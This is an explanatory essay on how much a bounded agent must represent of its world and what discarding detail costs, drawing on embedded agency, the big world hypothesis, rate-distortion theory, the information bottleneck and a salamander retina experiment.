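# Lossy, coarse-grained world models: how much a limited agent must represent, and what discarding detail costs

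## Why an agent inside the world needs a coarser model of it

A world model is the set of internal states that an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A driver's sense of the traffic ahead is a world model, and so is the part of a robot's software that estimates where a cup will land if the gripper opens. Such models are usually lossy, meaning that they represent many different situations in the same way. The driver keeps track of the lorry in front but ignores the temperature of its tyres. Researchers in information theory, statistical physics, neuroscience, economics and machine learning study how much an agent can leave out and how much the omissions harm its performance. These questions arise for any bounded agent, which is one with a fixed limit on memory, computation or information intake.

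Many theories of rational choice assume that an agent can hold a complete model of its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The standard mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

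*Embedded World-Models*, an essay in the same series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an exact model of Emmy's environment would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as the whole of her. This argument needs a qualification, because a part can carry a full description of the whole it belongs to. A quine, for example, is a short program that prints its own complete text. But a finite part cannot take a different state for every state the whole might be in. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a result of this kind. It shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it evolves deterministically or by chance. There are also obstacles other than storage. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of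 inference*, derived impossibility results for physical devices that observe, predict or recollect. These results hold whatever the laws of physics are, and they resemble Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

### Counting states

A 10-bit memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so it cannot have a separate state for each of the 1,048,576 states of a 20-bit world. Any rule that sets the memory according to the world sends an average of 1,024 world states to each memory state. Such a rule is a coarse-graining, a map that sends many detailed states of a system to one summary state. A thermometer also coarse-grains, since an enormous number of arrangements of air molecules all give a reading of 20 °C.

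An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 memory states, so in a 20-bit world each memory state must represent an average of 1,024 world states. Each extra bit in the world doubles that average, which reaches about a million in a 30-bit world. The agent can still group world states in many ways. In the 20-bit world, it could give 1,023 world states a memory state each and lump the remaining 1,047,553 together, or it could divide all the world states evenly among its memory states.

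If the agent's ten bits are among the world's twenty, its memory makes up half the world, which is a larger share than real agents have. It could copy the other half exactly, but only if it stored nothing else, such as a record of the past, a plan, or a rule for what happens next.

Keeping track of every possible state, as Alexei does, takes far more memory than storing one exact state. A list of which states of the 20-bit world are still possible needs one bit per state, or about a million bits. An arbitrary law for that world, written as a table giving the successor of every state, needs about 21 million bits.

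Coarse-graining also helps an agent learn. In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, a speculative paper on the physics of meaning, Li (2026) points out that an agent learns what follows from a situation by meeting it more than once. If N possible observations are equally likely, the chance of a repeat within T observations is roughly 1 − exp(−T²/2N). For 1,024 observations, that chance is about 39 per cent in the 20-bit world, but about one in two million if each observation has 40 bits. An agent that treated every distinct raw observation as a separate case would almost never see a case twice, however large its memory.

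### Does a short law help?

The laws of nature do not seem to be arbitrary tables of 21 million bits. They may be short, in which case a small agent could perhaps hold a complete description of the world. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, measured the information in a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The Mandelbrot set is endlessly intricate but contains very little information by this measure, because repeating the step z → z² + c defines it. Tegmark argued that the universe may be similar. If it began in a simple quantum state, and if the Schrödinger equation always holds, then its state today is a vast superposition of different histories that remain simple to describe when taken together. MIRI similarly concedes that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the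 initial conditions, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

A short law does not specify the current state, however. This follows from Tegmark's own argument, because an observer lives in one history, and describing one history takes an enormous amount of information. He compares it to drawing a random number between 0 and 1. The procedure fits in a sentence, but the number drawn almost always has endless digits with no pattern. Likewise, the law of the 20-bit world might be "move every bit one place to the left", but an agent that knows this law and none of the bits cannot predict any of them. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, asks whether physics deals with algorithmic information or only with apparent algorithmic information. An agent that has to act needs information about the particular history it is in.

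Even a short law can take too long to run. An agent with a deadline has to consider running time, which Tegmark rightly set aside as irrelevant to program length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. An observer with enough computing power to apply the rule over and over needs nothing else. One without it may still predict a good deal by learning the recurring objects (static blocks, oscillators and "gliders" that travel across the grid), their speeds and what happens when they collide, although this takes longer to describe than the rule itself.

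They tested the idea on a simpler automaton, rule 54, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two immediate neighbours. They trained two versions of a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models, to predict a row of cells many steps ahead. One version could work through the intermediate rows, while the other had to predict the final row directly. At low computing budgets the direct version did better, and it learned more structure as its budget grew. Above a threshold budget, the step-by-step version abruptly did better, with a much shorter description, probably because it had found the rule itself. Limits on time and memory can therefore favour different models, because the model that runs faster may be larger.

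Whether a usable shortcut exists depends on the system. When Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict 48 steps of three such automata on 64 cells, the models learned rule 15 quickly and rule 54 slowly, but made no progress on rule 30. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports that coarse-graining makes some automata predictable even though they have no shortcut at the level of single cells.

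### Measuring what a memory keeps

In information theory, the entropy of a variable X is the average surprise of its outcomes, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x), measured in bits. It is a lower bound on the average number of bits needed to communicate an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The 20-bit world has an entropy of 20 bits if all its states are equally likely.

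Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. A memory that copies the first ten bits of the 20-bit world has 10 bits of mutual information with it, which is the most any 10-bit memory can have.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a true distribution P and an agent's prediction Q, relative entropy in bits is Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)/Q(x). If an agent puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent when it is really 90, the relative entropy is 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite if the agent rules out something that can happen.

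In a Markov process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, the odds for a piece's next square depend on the square it occupies and not on how it got there. A sufficient statistic is a summary that can discard detail from the data without losing any information about a chosen unknown. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads in 100 flips is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 101 possible counts, so the count can be stored in 7 bits instead of the 100 needed for the full sequence.

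An agent may be left with a misspecified model, which is a model or set of models that does not include the true process. For example, a forecaster who considers only coins of fixed bias has a misspecified model of a coin whose bias drifts. MIRI calls the assumption that the agent's starting beliefs give the true environment at least some probability "realizability". Without it, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule still has one guarantee. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to 1,024 hypotheses, and each forecast is scored by log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened, so lower scores are better. The agent's total score will never exceed the best hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, however long the run and even if all 1,024 are false. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its stated probabilities may not match the frequencies, and its estimates of averages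 and hidden causes may be badly wrong. Deciding how to act on a model known to be wrong is a further problem.

### The big world hypothesis

Emmy's predicament also arises in reinforcement learning, where machines learn by trial and reward. The big world hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent cannot represent the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the best value function (its estimate of future reward) even with infinite data. This wording comes from Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a Canadian AI institute's notice of a talk by Javed, a doctoral student at the University of Alberta. Since more data can't make up for being too small, such an agent has to keep relearning whichever part of the world it is currently in. Javed concluded that methods that never stop learning and need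 little computation were promising.

The size of the world relative to an agent's memory also affects which habits of mind count as errors. Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* calls a learning problem a small world if it has far fewer possible states than the agent's memory, and a big world otherwise. In small worlds, the best use of a limited memory is almost Bayesian. In big worlds, it departs significantly from Bayes' rule, and habits such as neglecting correlations or staying overconfident can be optimal, though they never are in small worlds.

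The simplest way to study a small agent is to limit its capacity. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) cap the mutual information between everything the agent has observed and its current internal state. They measure the agent's error as the long-run average relative entropy between the forecast based on the full history and the forecast based on the agent's state. In the kind of world they want for testing, error falls as a power of capacity. If the power is one, a tenfold increase in capacity cuts the error tenfold, however large the agent already is. In many classical statistical problems, error falls exponentially instead, so a moderately large agent has little to gain from more capacity.

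Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such a cap is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that it limits what can be gained by making the agent larger. They instead derive the limit from the agent's position in the world. They start with a world that contains no agent. It is a Markov process that is universal, meaning that its dynamics can carry out any computation, and local, meaning that every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life on an infinite grid is an example. An agent is then an automaton that occupies a finite patch of this world. Some of its cells serve as inputs, some as outputs, and others hold its internal state. The world's ordinary dynamics update that state and produce the agent's actions. If the outside can affect the internal cells only through the inputs, this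 setup is mathematically equivalent to a standard one in reinforcement learning, in which an agent with a memory acts in a partially observed environment.

The patch has finitely many internal states and the world has infinitely many, so the patch cannot have a separate state for each state of the world. Ten two-coloured cells, for example, have 1,024 states, so on a constant input they must return to an earlier state within 1,024 updates and repeat the same cycle from then on. Lewandowski and colleagues also note that an automaton has a minimum size, so it cannot read or write arbitrarily small parts of its world, and that the world may need several steps to carry out one step of the automaton. The agent's view is therefore coarse in both space and time, even if it forgets nothing.

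This makes the limit inescapable at every size, whereas an experimenter can always raise a cap. But it is less informative about how much the limit hurts performance. A thermostat cannot represent most of an infinite universe, yet it controls the heating well. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent loses by ceasing to learn, but only for their own objective, "interactivity", which rewards behaviour that is complex yet predictable from the agent's past. In the version they use for learning agents, the score drops to zero as soon as the agent's predictions stop changing, so the objective comes close to rewarding continued learning by definition. The proof therefore does not show whether a larger memory would help a car drive, which depends on what driving requires.

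### How much, which, and at what cost

The number of bits an agent can keep does not settle which distinctions it should keep. Suppose that in the 20-bit world an agent's reward depends only on whether the number of ones is odd or even. A memory that copies the first ten bits has as much mutual information with the world as any 10-bit memory can have, yet it does not help the agent guess which. A one-bit memory that records whether the number is odd or even is always right. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that forgetting does harm only when the lost information bears on the future.

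How much an agent loses by discarding detail depends on the measure. An agent in Lisbon that knows nothing about tomorrow's weather in Perth will score badly on relative entropy if the test includes Perth, but it loses no reward if it never has to do anything about Perth.

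## An organism with a limited sensory code: the price of each level of accuracy

An animal watching tall grass gains little by telling a tiger from a lion, since it should run from both, but it may die if it mistakes a tiger for a bush. Rate-distortion theory assigns each mistake a penalty, the distortion d(x, x̂), for representing state x of the world as state x̂. The penalty need not be symmetric, since mistaking a bush for a tiger only wastes a sprint. The theory then gives the fewest bits of information that can keep the average distortion below a chosen level. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017), the source of the tiger and lion example, uses the theory to work out how much an organism must perceive as its surroundings grow more complicated.

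In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon asked how many bits are needed to reproduce a signal to a given accuracy, and he returned to the question in 1959. A continuous signal, such as a sound wave, can take infinitely many values, so reproducing it exactly would take infinitely many bits. But listeners only want it reproduced to within some tolerance, and Shannon showed that each tolerance requires a definite minimum number of bits.

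### The rate-distortion function

A sensory code is a set of probabilities p(x̂|x), which give the chance that the organism perceives x̂ when the true state is x. Every code has an average distortion, and it has a rate, which is the mutual information between the state and the percept. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate of any code that keeps average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all codes p(x̂|x) with Σ p(x) p(x̂|x) d(x, x̂) ≤ D.

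The function never rises as D grows, because a looser limit allows every code that a tighter one does. It reaches zero when D equals the average penalty the organism would suffer if it perceived nothing and always made the same best guess.

Shannon proved that a channel carrying R(D) bits per observation is enough to get as close as desired to distortion D, and that a smaller channel is not. To show that R(D) bits are enough, he considered messages of n observations each. Sender and receiver agree on a random list of slightly more than 2^(nR) representative messages. If n is large, the source's message will almost certainly be close enough to one of these representatives for it to serve as a substitute. The sender then transmits only that representative's position on the list.

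### Finding the best code

To find the best code, one can fold the limit on distortion into the quantity to be minimised, which becomes I(X;X̂) + βD. The multiplier β sets how much accuracy matters relative to information, and each value of β picks out the point on the curve where the slope is −β. The best code at that point satisfies two equations:

p(x̂|x) = q(x̂) exp(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x)

q(x̂) = Σ p(x) p(x̂|x)

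Here q(x̂) is how often the organism has percept x̂ overall, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. The exponential makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. Shannon found a formula of this kind in 1948, but he thought such solutions were too hard to evaluate to be of much use. The difficulty is that the code and q each depend on the other. In 1972 Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for finding both, which is to guess q, solve for the code, use the code to correct q, and repeat.

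Suppose tigers, lions and bushes are equally common. The penalty is 1 for confusing the two cats, 4 for taking a bush for either cat, and 10 for taking a cat for a bush. With β set to 1, the calculation starts by giving each percept a q of one third. For a real tiger, the exponentials are 1 for "tiger", 0.37 for "lion" and 0.00005 for "bush". Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 73 per cent, 27 per cent and almost zero. A real lion gives the same probabilities with the two cats swapped, and a real bush is perceived as "bush" 96.5 per cent of the time. Averaging over the three states gives a new q of 33.9 per cent for each cat and 32.2 per cent for the bush. The next round uses these figures in place of the thirds, which makes the organism slightly more likely to perceive cats, and the numbers converge after a few rounds.

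The finished code uses 0.94 bits per observation and has an average penalty of 0.23. Telling all three states apart would take 1.58 bits. An organism that treated every lion as a tiger would use 0.92 bits, but its average penalty would be 0.33. The finished code saves some of its bits by occasionally mistaking a bush for a cat. Raising β to 3 lowers the average penalty to 0.03 but increases the code to 1.40 bits, and running the procedure for many values of β traces the whole curve.

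### Coins and temperatures

Suppose the record is of fair coin tosses and the penalty is 1 for each toss remembered wrongly, so that D is the error rate. A record with error rate D leaves at most H(D) bits of uncertainty about each toss, where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The record must therefore carry at least 1 − H(D) bits per toss, and Shannon's theorem shows that long records can come as close to this minimum as desired. So R(D) = 1 − H(D) for error rates up to one half.

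With half a bit per toss, the lowest possible error rate is about 11 per cent. Storing every second toss and guessing the others also takes half a bit per toss, but gives an error rate of 25 per cent, because it wastes memory on getting half of the tosses exactly right. Spreading the errors over all the tosses takes less memory. For example, one can divide the tosses into threes, store whichever side came up more often in each group, and recall all three tosses as that side. This also gives an error rate of 25 per cent, but takes only a third of a bit per toss.

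Longer blocks do even better. A sequence of 1,000 tosses has about 2⁵⁰⁰ neighbours that differ from it in at most 110 places. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ well-chosen representatives can cover nearly all of them, and 500 bits are enough to identify one.

The other standard example is a Gaussian (bell-curve) quantity with variance σ², penalized by squared error. Shannon's result for noise-like signals amounts to R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per reading, where D is the mean squared error and is below σ². Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter and halves the typical error. If temperatures vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 8 °C, an organism that perceives nothing has a typical error of 8 °C. One bit per reading can reduce this to 4 °C, two bits to 2 °C and three bits to 1 °C, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero.

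### When the world gains more states

In a world of N equally likely states, perfect perception takes log₂ N bits. Marzen and DeDeo asked how the number of bits grows with N if the organism tolerates some error. They made artificial environments by drawing the penalty for each possible confusion at random, from either an exponential distribution or a lognormal one, which produces more very large penalties. Correct perception had no penalty. In some environments they added a fixed amount to the penalty for every confusion, which set a minimum penalty for any error. They used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute rate-distortion curves for environments of up to a few hundred states. With 100 states or more, different random draws gave nearly identical curves.

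As the number of states N increased, the number of bits the organism needed kept growing in proportion to log N if it tolerated an average distortion below d_min, the smallest penalty for any confusion. If it tolerated more than d_min, the number of bits levelled off.

Below d_min, the required rate grows with the number of states because the organism must still identify the exact state some of the time. Suppose every confusion carries a penalty of at least d_min = 1 and the organism tolerates an average penalty of D = 0.5. It must then identify the exact state at least half the time, and naming one state among N takes log₂ N bits. For large N, the lower bound on the rate is roughly (1 − D/d_min) log₂ N. In this example, the exact bound is 4 bits for 1,024 states and 9 bits for 1,048,576.

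Above d_min, some confusions have penalties small enough to allow every time. Let P be the chance that a randomly drawn penalty is below D. Each state then has about NP stand-ins, meaning other states that can represent it with a penalty below D, and the organism can pick one of them at random as its percept. The organism has log₂ N bits of uncertainty before perceiving anything and log₂ NP bits afterwards, when about NP states remain possible. The percept therefore provides log₂(1/P) bits, which does not depend on N. With exponential penalties, this code needs 6.6 bits to keep the average penalty within 1 per cent of the average from random guessing, and 10 bits to keep it within 0.1 per cent. The best codes in the simulations needed fewer bits. Very large penalties made no difference to the plateau, because each state needs only enough harmless stand-ins and the organism can avoid the dangerous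 ones.

Marzen and DeDeo take an organism's total cost to be D + r/β, where r is its rate and 1/β is the energy it spends per unit of rate. They conclude that as evolution makes neurons more efficient, β rises and finer perception becomes worth having. But staying below d_min requires β to grow with log N. If the surroundings become complicated faster than that, the organism slips back to the threshold, where it can only just make the least important distinctions, a state they call "poised perception". They predict that harmless species should resemble the poisonous species they imitate about as closely as two poisonous species resemble each other, because predators have no reason to see more finely than that. This prediction comes from a model, and they offer no measurements of real predators.

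The plateau occurs only if the number of stand-ins grows as fast as the number of states. This happens when penalties are random, and it still happened when Marzen and DeDeo introduced some correlation between them. It doesn't happen for the Gaussian temperature. If the standard deviation doubles from 8 °C to 16 °C, the new extremes cannot stand in for the old readings, and the organism needs one more bit to keep the same accuracy. A bird may thus need no extra bits in a forest with ten times as many kinds of harmless beetle, but it would need more if there were ten times as many kinds of predator, each requiring a different escape.

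Similar trade-offs arise when an agent chooses among routes. Baryshnikov and Onaran (2026), in *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation*, study how the travel cost of the best route depends on the logarithm of the number of routes considered.

### Human memory for colours

Working memory holds a few items for a few seconds, and experimenters can strain its limited capacity by adding items. In a typical experiment, people see several coloured shapes, wait while the screen is blank, and then mark the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, modelled such tasks with a population of neurons that carries out the Blahut–Arimoto equations. The penalty for an error depends on the angle between the true and reported colours. The multiplier β acts as the neurons' sensitivity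 to the stimulus and adjusts to keep the information rate near a fixed capacity.

People's reports are known to drift towards the colour they saw on the previous trial, and the model predicts that this drift should grow with the number of colours they have to remember. In the equation for the best code, the chance of a percept depends both on its overall frequency q and on how well it matches the stimulus. Remembering more colours spreads the capacity more thinly and lowers β, which gives q more weight relative to the match. Since the neurons keep updating q from recent trials, this extra weight should increase the drift.

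Jakob and Gershman tested this on existing data from 90 people who had remembered either one colour or three. They dropped trials with errors above 45 degrees and measured how far the remaining reports were biased towards the previous colour. The bias was stronger with three colours (p < 0.05, compared with 20,000 random reshufflings of the trials). They also compared their model with an earlier neural model and two simplified versions of their own. They fitted the models to one experiment with seven participants, then applied them to other data without refitting. The full model was the most probable in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the experiment used for fitting, where the results hardly distinguished between the models.

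The colour result supports the theory because it confirmed a new prediction, but it is not decisive. Anyone who combines noisy memories with expectations in a Bayesian way will also rely more on recent experience when the memories get noisier, whether or not their brain is minimising bits. The carry-over to new experiments without refitting is stronger evidence, although all four models compared are closely related.

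### How compression warps a learned code

A rate-distortion curve shows how many bits each level of accuracy requires, but not what the resulting representations look like. D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, examined these representations in β-variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image through a noisy bottleneck and then reconstruct it. Their training objective closely resembles the Lagrangian above. Each image was 13 pixels square and showed two vertical "corridors", one in the upper half and one in the lower, each in any of 13 horizontal positions. Specifying both positions exactly takes 7.4 bits, and the networks' capacities ranged from about 0.4 to 14 bits per image.

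At the highest capacity, the network arranged the images internally in a square, with each corridor's position along one axis. At the lowest, the images bunched at the square's corners, around four prototypes that placed each corridor simply on the left or the right. D'Amato and colleagues then changed the training set so that the lower corridor was ten times more likely to be in one of the seven leftmost positions. The low-capacity network kept some detail about these common images but stopped representing the rare ones. Given an image with the lower corridor on the right, it reconstructed the image with that corridor on the left, at position 3.

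Adding a task changed what information the networks needed to keep. A network that also had to judge whether the corridors lined up scored 0.8 out of 1 at the lowest capacity, while one that had to sort the images into 25 combinations of positions needed the highest capacity to reach that score. The images were the same, so the difference came from which confusions counted as errors in each task.

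### Where the penalties come from

Rate-distortion theory takes the distortion measure as given, and all its recommendations depend on it. Shannon wrote that the ear and brain implicitly determine how bad each error in speech or music is, and that enough experiments could in principle reveal the measure. An engineer can choose one. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows any non-negative function, so distortion can also be the value an agent loses by planning with a simplified state. Evolution has set the penalties for an animal's errors, but nobody has specified them.

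Any pattern of errors can be made to look optimal by choosing penalties to fit it, because the equation for the best code also works in reverse. One can set β to 1 and define d(x, x̂) as −ln[p(x̂|x)/q(x̂)], adding a constant for each x to avoid negative penalties. So a researcher who infers the penalties from an organism's errors cannot then cite the same errors as evidence that the organism is efficient. Jakob and Gershman partly avoid this problem by choosing the form of their penalty in advance and testing it on new experiments. Marzen and DeDeo avoid it by looking for results that hold for almost any random set of penalties, but such results reveal little about any particular animal.

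Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, point out that the theory also assumes a known distribution of observations, whereas a brain has to learn it. They also note that human memory errors do not resemble the blocky artefacts of a compressed photograph. They therefore derive both the distribution and the penalties from a learned model of the environment, so that memory keeps the hidden variables the model uses to explain observations. This fits the finding that skilled chess players recall realistic board positions better than shuffled ones, because a model trained on real games compresses realistic positions better. But the variables that best explain ordinary experience may not be the ones that matter most to survival. The low-capacity network that stopped representing rare images would have done so even if those images had shown dangerous predators.

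### Long blocks and single sightings

Shannon's guarantee also relies on encoding many observations together. An animal cannot wait that long to interpret the first one, so practical codes fall short of the ideal. If an organism must encode each Gaussian temperature separately with one bit, its best code records whether the reading is above or below average. The mean squared error is then 36 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent for long blocks. Lloyd (1977), in *Rate vs. Fidelity for the Binary Source*, showed that fixed rules for simplifying a stream of coin tosses cannot attain the ideal bound if they treat every position alike. Rules that cannot look ahead face an even stricter bound.

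These shortfalls all go in one direction, because a code needs long blocks to approach R(D) but no code of any length can beat it. As *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains, the limit applies to any case of incomplete information about a random event, not just data compression. Marzen and DeDeo's lower bound therefore applies to an animal that has to react to each sighting at once. If the animal tolerates less error than the mildest confusion causes, the capacity it needs still grows with log N.

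The plateau also remains, at least for Marzen and DeDeo's exponential penalties. Suppose the organism has 100 percepts, chosen at random from the N states, and represents each state by the percept with the lowest penalty for that state. The smallest of 100 independent exponential penalties averages one hundredth of the mean, so the organism's average penalty is about 1 per cent of the penalty for random guessing, however many states there are. Naming one of 100 percepts takes 6.6 bits, as many as Marzen and DeDeo's random code needs, and this organism can respond to each sighting as it comes.

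## The salamander retina: keeping only what predicts

Rate-distortion theory requires a penalty for each possible error, but for most natural signals nobody knows those penalties. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed instead choosing a second variable and keeping the information the signal carries about it. In the paper's speech example, a transcript has far fewer bits than the sound wave, so a listener who wants only the words can discard the accent, the pitch and the echo of the room. Identifying the speaker requires different features of the same recording.

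For an animal, an obvious second variable is the future. Eyes take time to turn light into nerve signals and muscles take time to move, so an animal always acts on slightly outdated information. The retina also has to discard a great deal. Everything the brain learns from the eye comes from the retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, whose fibres run down the optic nerve. *Is the Retina Optimized for Prediction?* (Salisbury, 2018) reports that light-sensitive cells outnumber ganglion cells by about a hundred to one in the outer parts of the retina. If evolution has shaped the retina for prediction, the few bits that get through should be those that best predict what the animal will see next.

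### The information bottleneck

Let X be the signal, Y the variable of interest and M the memory that stands in for X. A code p(m|x) gives the chance of storing memory m when the signal is x. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the code that minimises

I(X;M) − β I(M;Y).

The first term counts the bits that the memory holds about the signal, and the second counts the bits it provides about Y. The multiplier β sets how many bits of storage one bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best code stores nothing, and as β rises the code draws finer distinctions. Tishby and colleagues proved that the best code satisfies three equations:

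p(m|x) = q(m) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|m)]) / Z(x)

q(m) = Σ p(x) p(m|x)

p(y|m) = Σ p(y|x) p(m|x) p(x) / q(m)

The first two equations have the same form as those for the best sensory code, except that the penalty is now D, the relative entropy (in natural logarithms) between the forecast of Y from the full signal and the forecast from the memory. This penalty follows from the minimisation, rather than being assumed by Tishby and colleagues. Two signals that give the same forecast can therefore share a memory without increasing the penalty, however different they look. By the third equation, the forecast attached to a memory is the average of the forecasts from all the signals stored under it. The Blahut–Arimoto method also solves these equations if each round updates the forecasts as well. It always converges, though not always to the best code.

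Suppose a walker sees one of four equally common morning skies. Two of them bring rain by evening 90 per cent of the time, and the other two bring it 10 per cent of the time. Remembering the exact sky takes 2 bits and remembering only which pair it belongs to takes 1 bit, but both provide 0.53 bits about the rain. If the walker can store only half a bit, the best code records the wrong pair about 11 per cent of the time and provides 0.30 bits about the rain. In this example, each stored bit provides at most 0.64 bits about the rain, so the best code stores nothing if β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

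At very high β, the code separates two signals only if they lead to different forecasts. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects this limit to causal states, which are classes of pasts that give the same probabilities for the future.

### How much of the past bears on the future

When X is the past and Y is the future, the most that any memory can provide is the mutual information between the two. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, call this the predictive information. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of observations of length T, then a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

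S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

bits. For fair coin tosses, S(T) is T bits, so the sum is zero and the past reveals nothing about the future. For a light that alternates between red and green, every stretch has an entropy of 1 bit, because the only uncertainty is which colour came first. The sum is then 1 bit. In general S(T) has a part that grows in proportion to T and a part that grows more slowly. The proportional part cancels, so only the slower part is predictive. It follows that as observations accumulate, the predictive share of them shrinks towards zero.

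Bialek and colleagues found that predictive information can behave in three ways as the observed past gets longer. They illustrated these with simulated strings of a billion "spins", each pointing up or down. In the first string, each spin influenced its immediate neighbours with a fixed strength. The predictive information stayed constant because only the latest spin helps to predict the next. In the second, they drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins. An observer can learn the current strength from the recent past, but the estimate improves more and more slowly, and the predictive information grew as the logarithm of the length observed. In the third, spins at any distance could influence each other, with random strengths that tended to weaken with distance. Longer stretches reveal influences that shorter ones cannot, and the predictive information grew as a power of the length.

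Logarithmic growth is typical of a process with a fixed number of unknown parameters. Each doubling of the data adds about half a bit of predictive information per parameter. A coin of unknown bias has one parameter, the bias itself. If all biases are equally likely at the start, 100 flips have an entropy of about 75 bits, but only 2.7 of those bits help predict later flips. After 1,000 flips, the predictive information is still only 4.4 bits. Power-law growth means there is always more structure to find. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a short companion paper, reports power-law growth in Shannon's experiment on how well people predict English text.

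These growth rates matter to a bounded agent because a memory that keeps everything predictive needs at least as many bits as the predictive information, and may need more. For example, the number of heads in 100 flips provides only 2.7 bits about the future but takes nearly 7 bits to store. If predictive information stays finite, a fixed memory may always be enough. If it keeps growing, a fixed memory will miss more and more of it, slowly if the growth is logarithmic and much faster if it follows a power law.

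An agent that cannot keep everything predictive faces the bottleneck's trade-off between memory and prediction. If it keeps I_past bits about the past, it can have at most I*_future bits about the future. This bound never exceeds I_past, because a memory's information about the future comes only through the past. As I_past grows, the bound levels off at the predictive information. Any real memory lies on or below the curve of I*_future against I_past, so an eye's distance below the curve shows how much more predictive its bits could be.

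### A bar with inertia

Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, made this measurement in the larval tiger salamander. They laid a piece of retina on an array of 252 electrodes, showed it a dark bar moving on a grey screen, and recorded 53 ganglion cells. The bar's position x and velocity v changed 60 times a second according to

x′ = x + vΔ

v′ = (1 − ΓΔ)v − ω²xΔ + a random kick,

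where Δ is one sixtieth of a second. With the values they chose for Γ and ω, the bar lost a third of its velocity in each frame while a spring-like force pulled it towards the centre. Its inertia made it partly predictable and the kicks kept it from being fully so.

This bar's present position and velocity contain everything its past can reveal about its future. But specifying both exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a limited memory can only narrow them down to a region, which Palmer and colleagues drew as an ellipse. Ellipses of equal area use equal numbers of bits, but a narrow one can be precise about position or about velocity. In their example, 0.42 bits provided 0.40 bits of information about the bar one frame later when used mainly for position, but only 0.18 when used mainly for velocity.

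Sachdeva, Mora and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal prediction with resource constraints using the information bottleneck*, solved the problem exactly for motion of this kind. They found that whether position or velocity is more useful to remember depends on the damping and on how far ahead one needs to predict. With few bits, the best memory is a single noisy number that mixes position and velocity. In one case they worked through, storing velocity more precisely became worthwhile only when the memory had more bits.

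To measure what real cells reveal about the future, an experiment must repeat the same future many times after different pasts. Palmer and colleagues generated a trajectory of 10 million frames, searched it for stretches that ended in the same two positions, and joined these stretches to a single continuation. They made 30 futures, each with 100 different pasts, and each past and future lasted about 0.8 seconds. If the cells' responses before a future begins vary with which future is coming, they carry predictive information. A ganglion cell almost always fires once or not at all in one frame, so the response of five cells can be written as a string of five zeros and ones.

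One group of five cells held 0.11 bits about the past. A group with that much information about the past can hold at most 0.097 bits about the future, and this group reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of that bound. Its information about more distant futures also declined as the bound did, within the error bars. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group that came close to the bound. These figures are from the 2013 preprint; the journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015.

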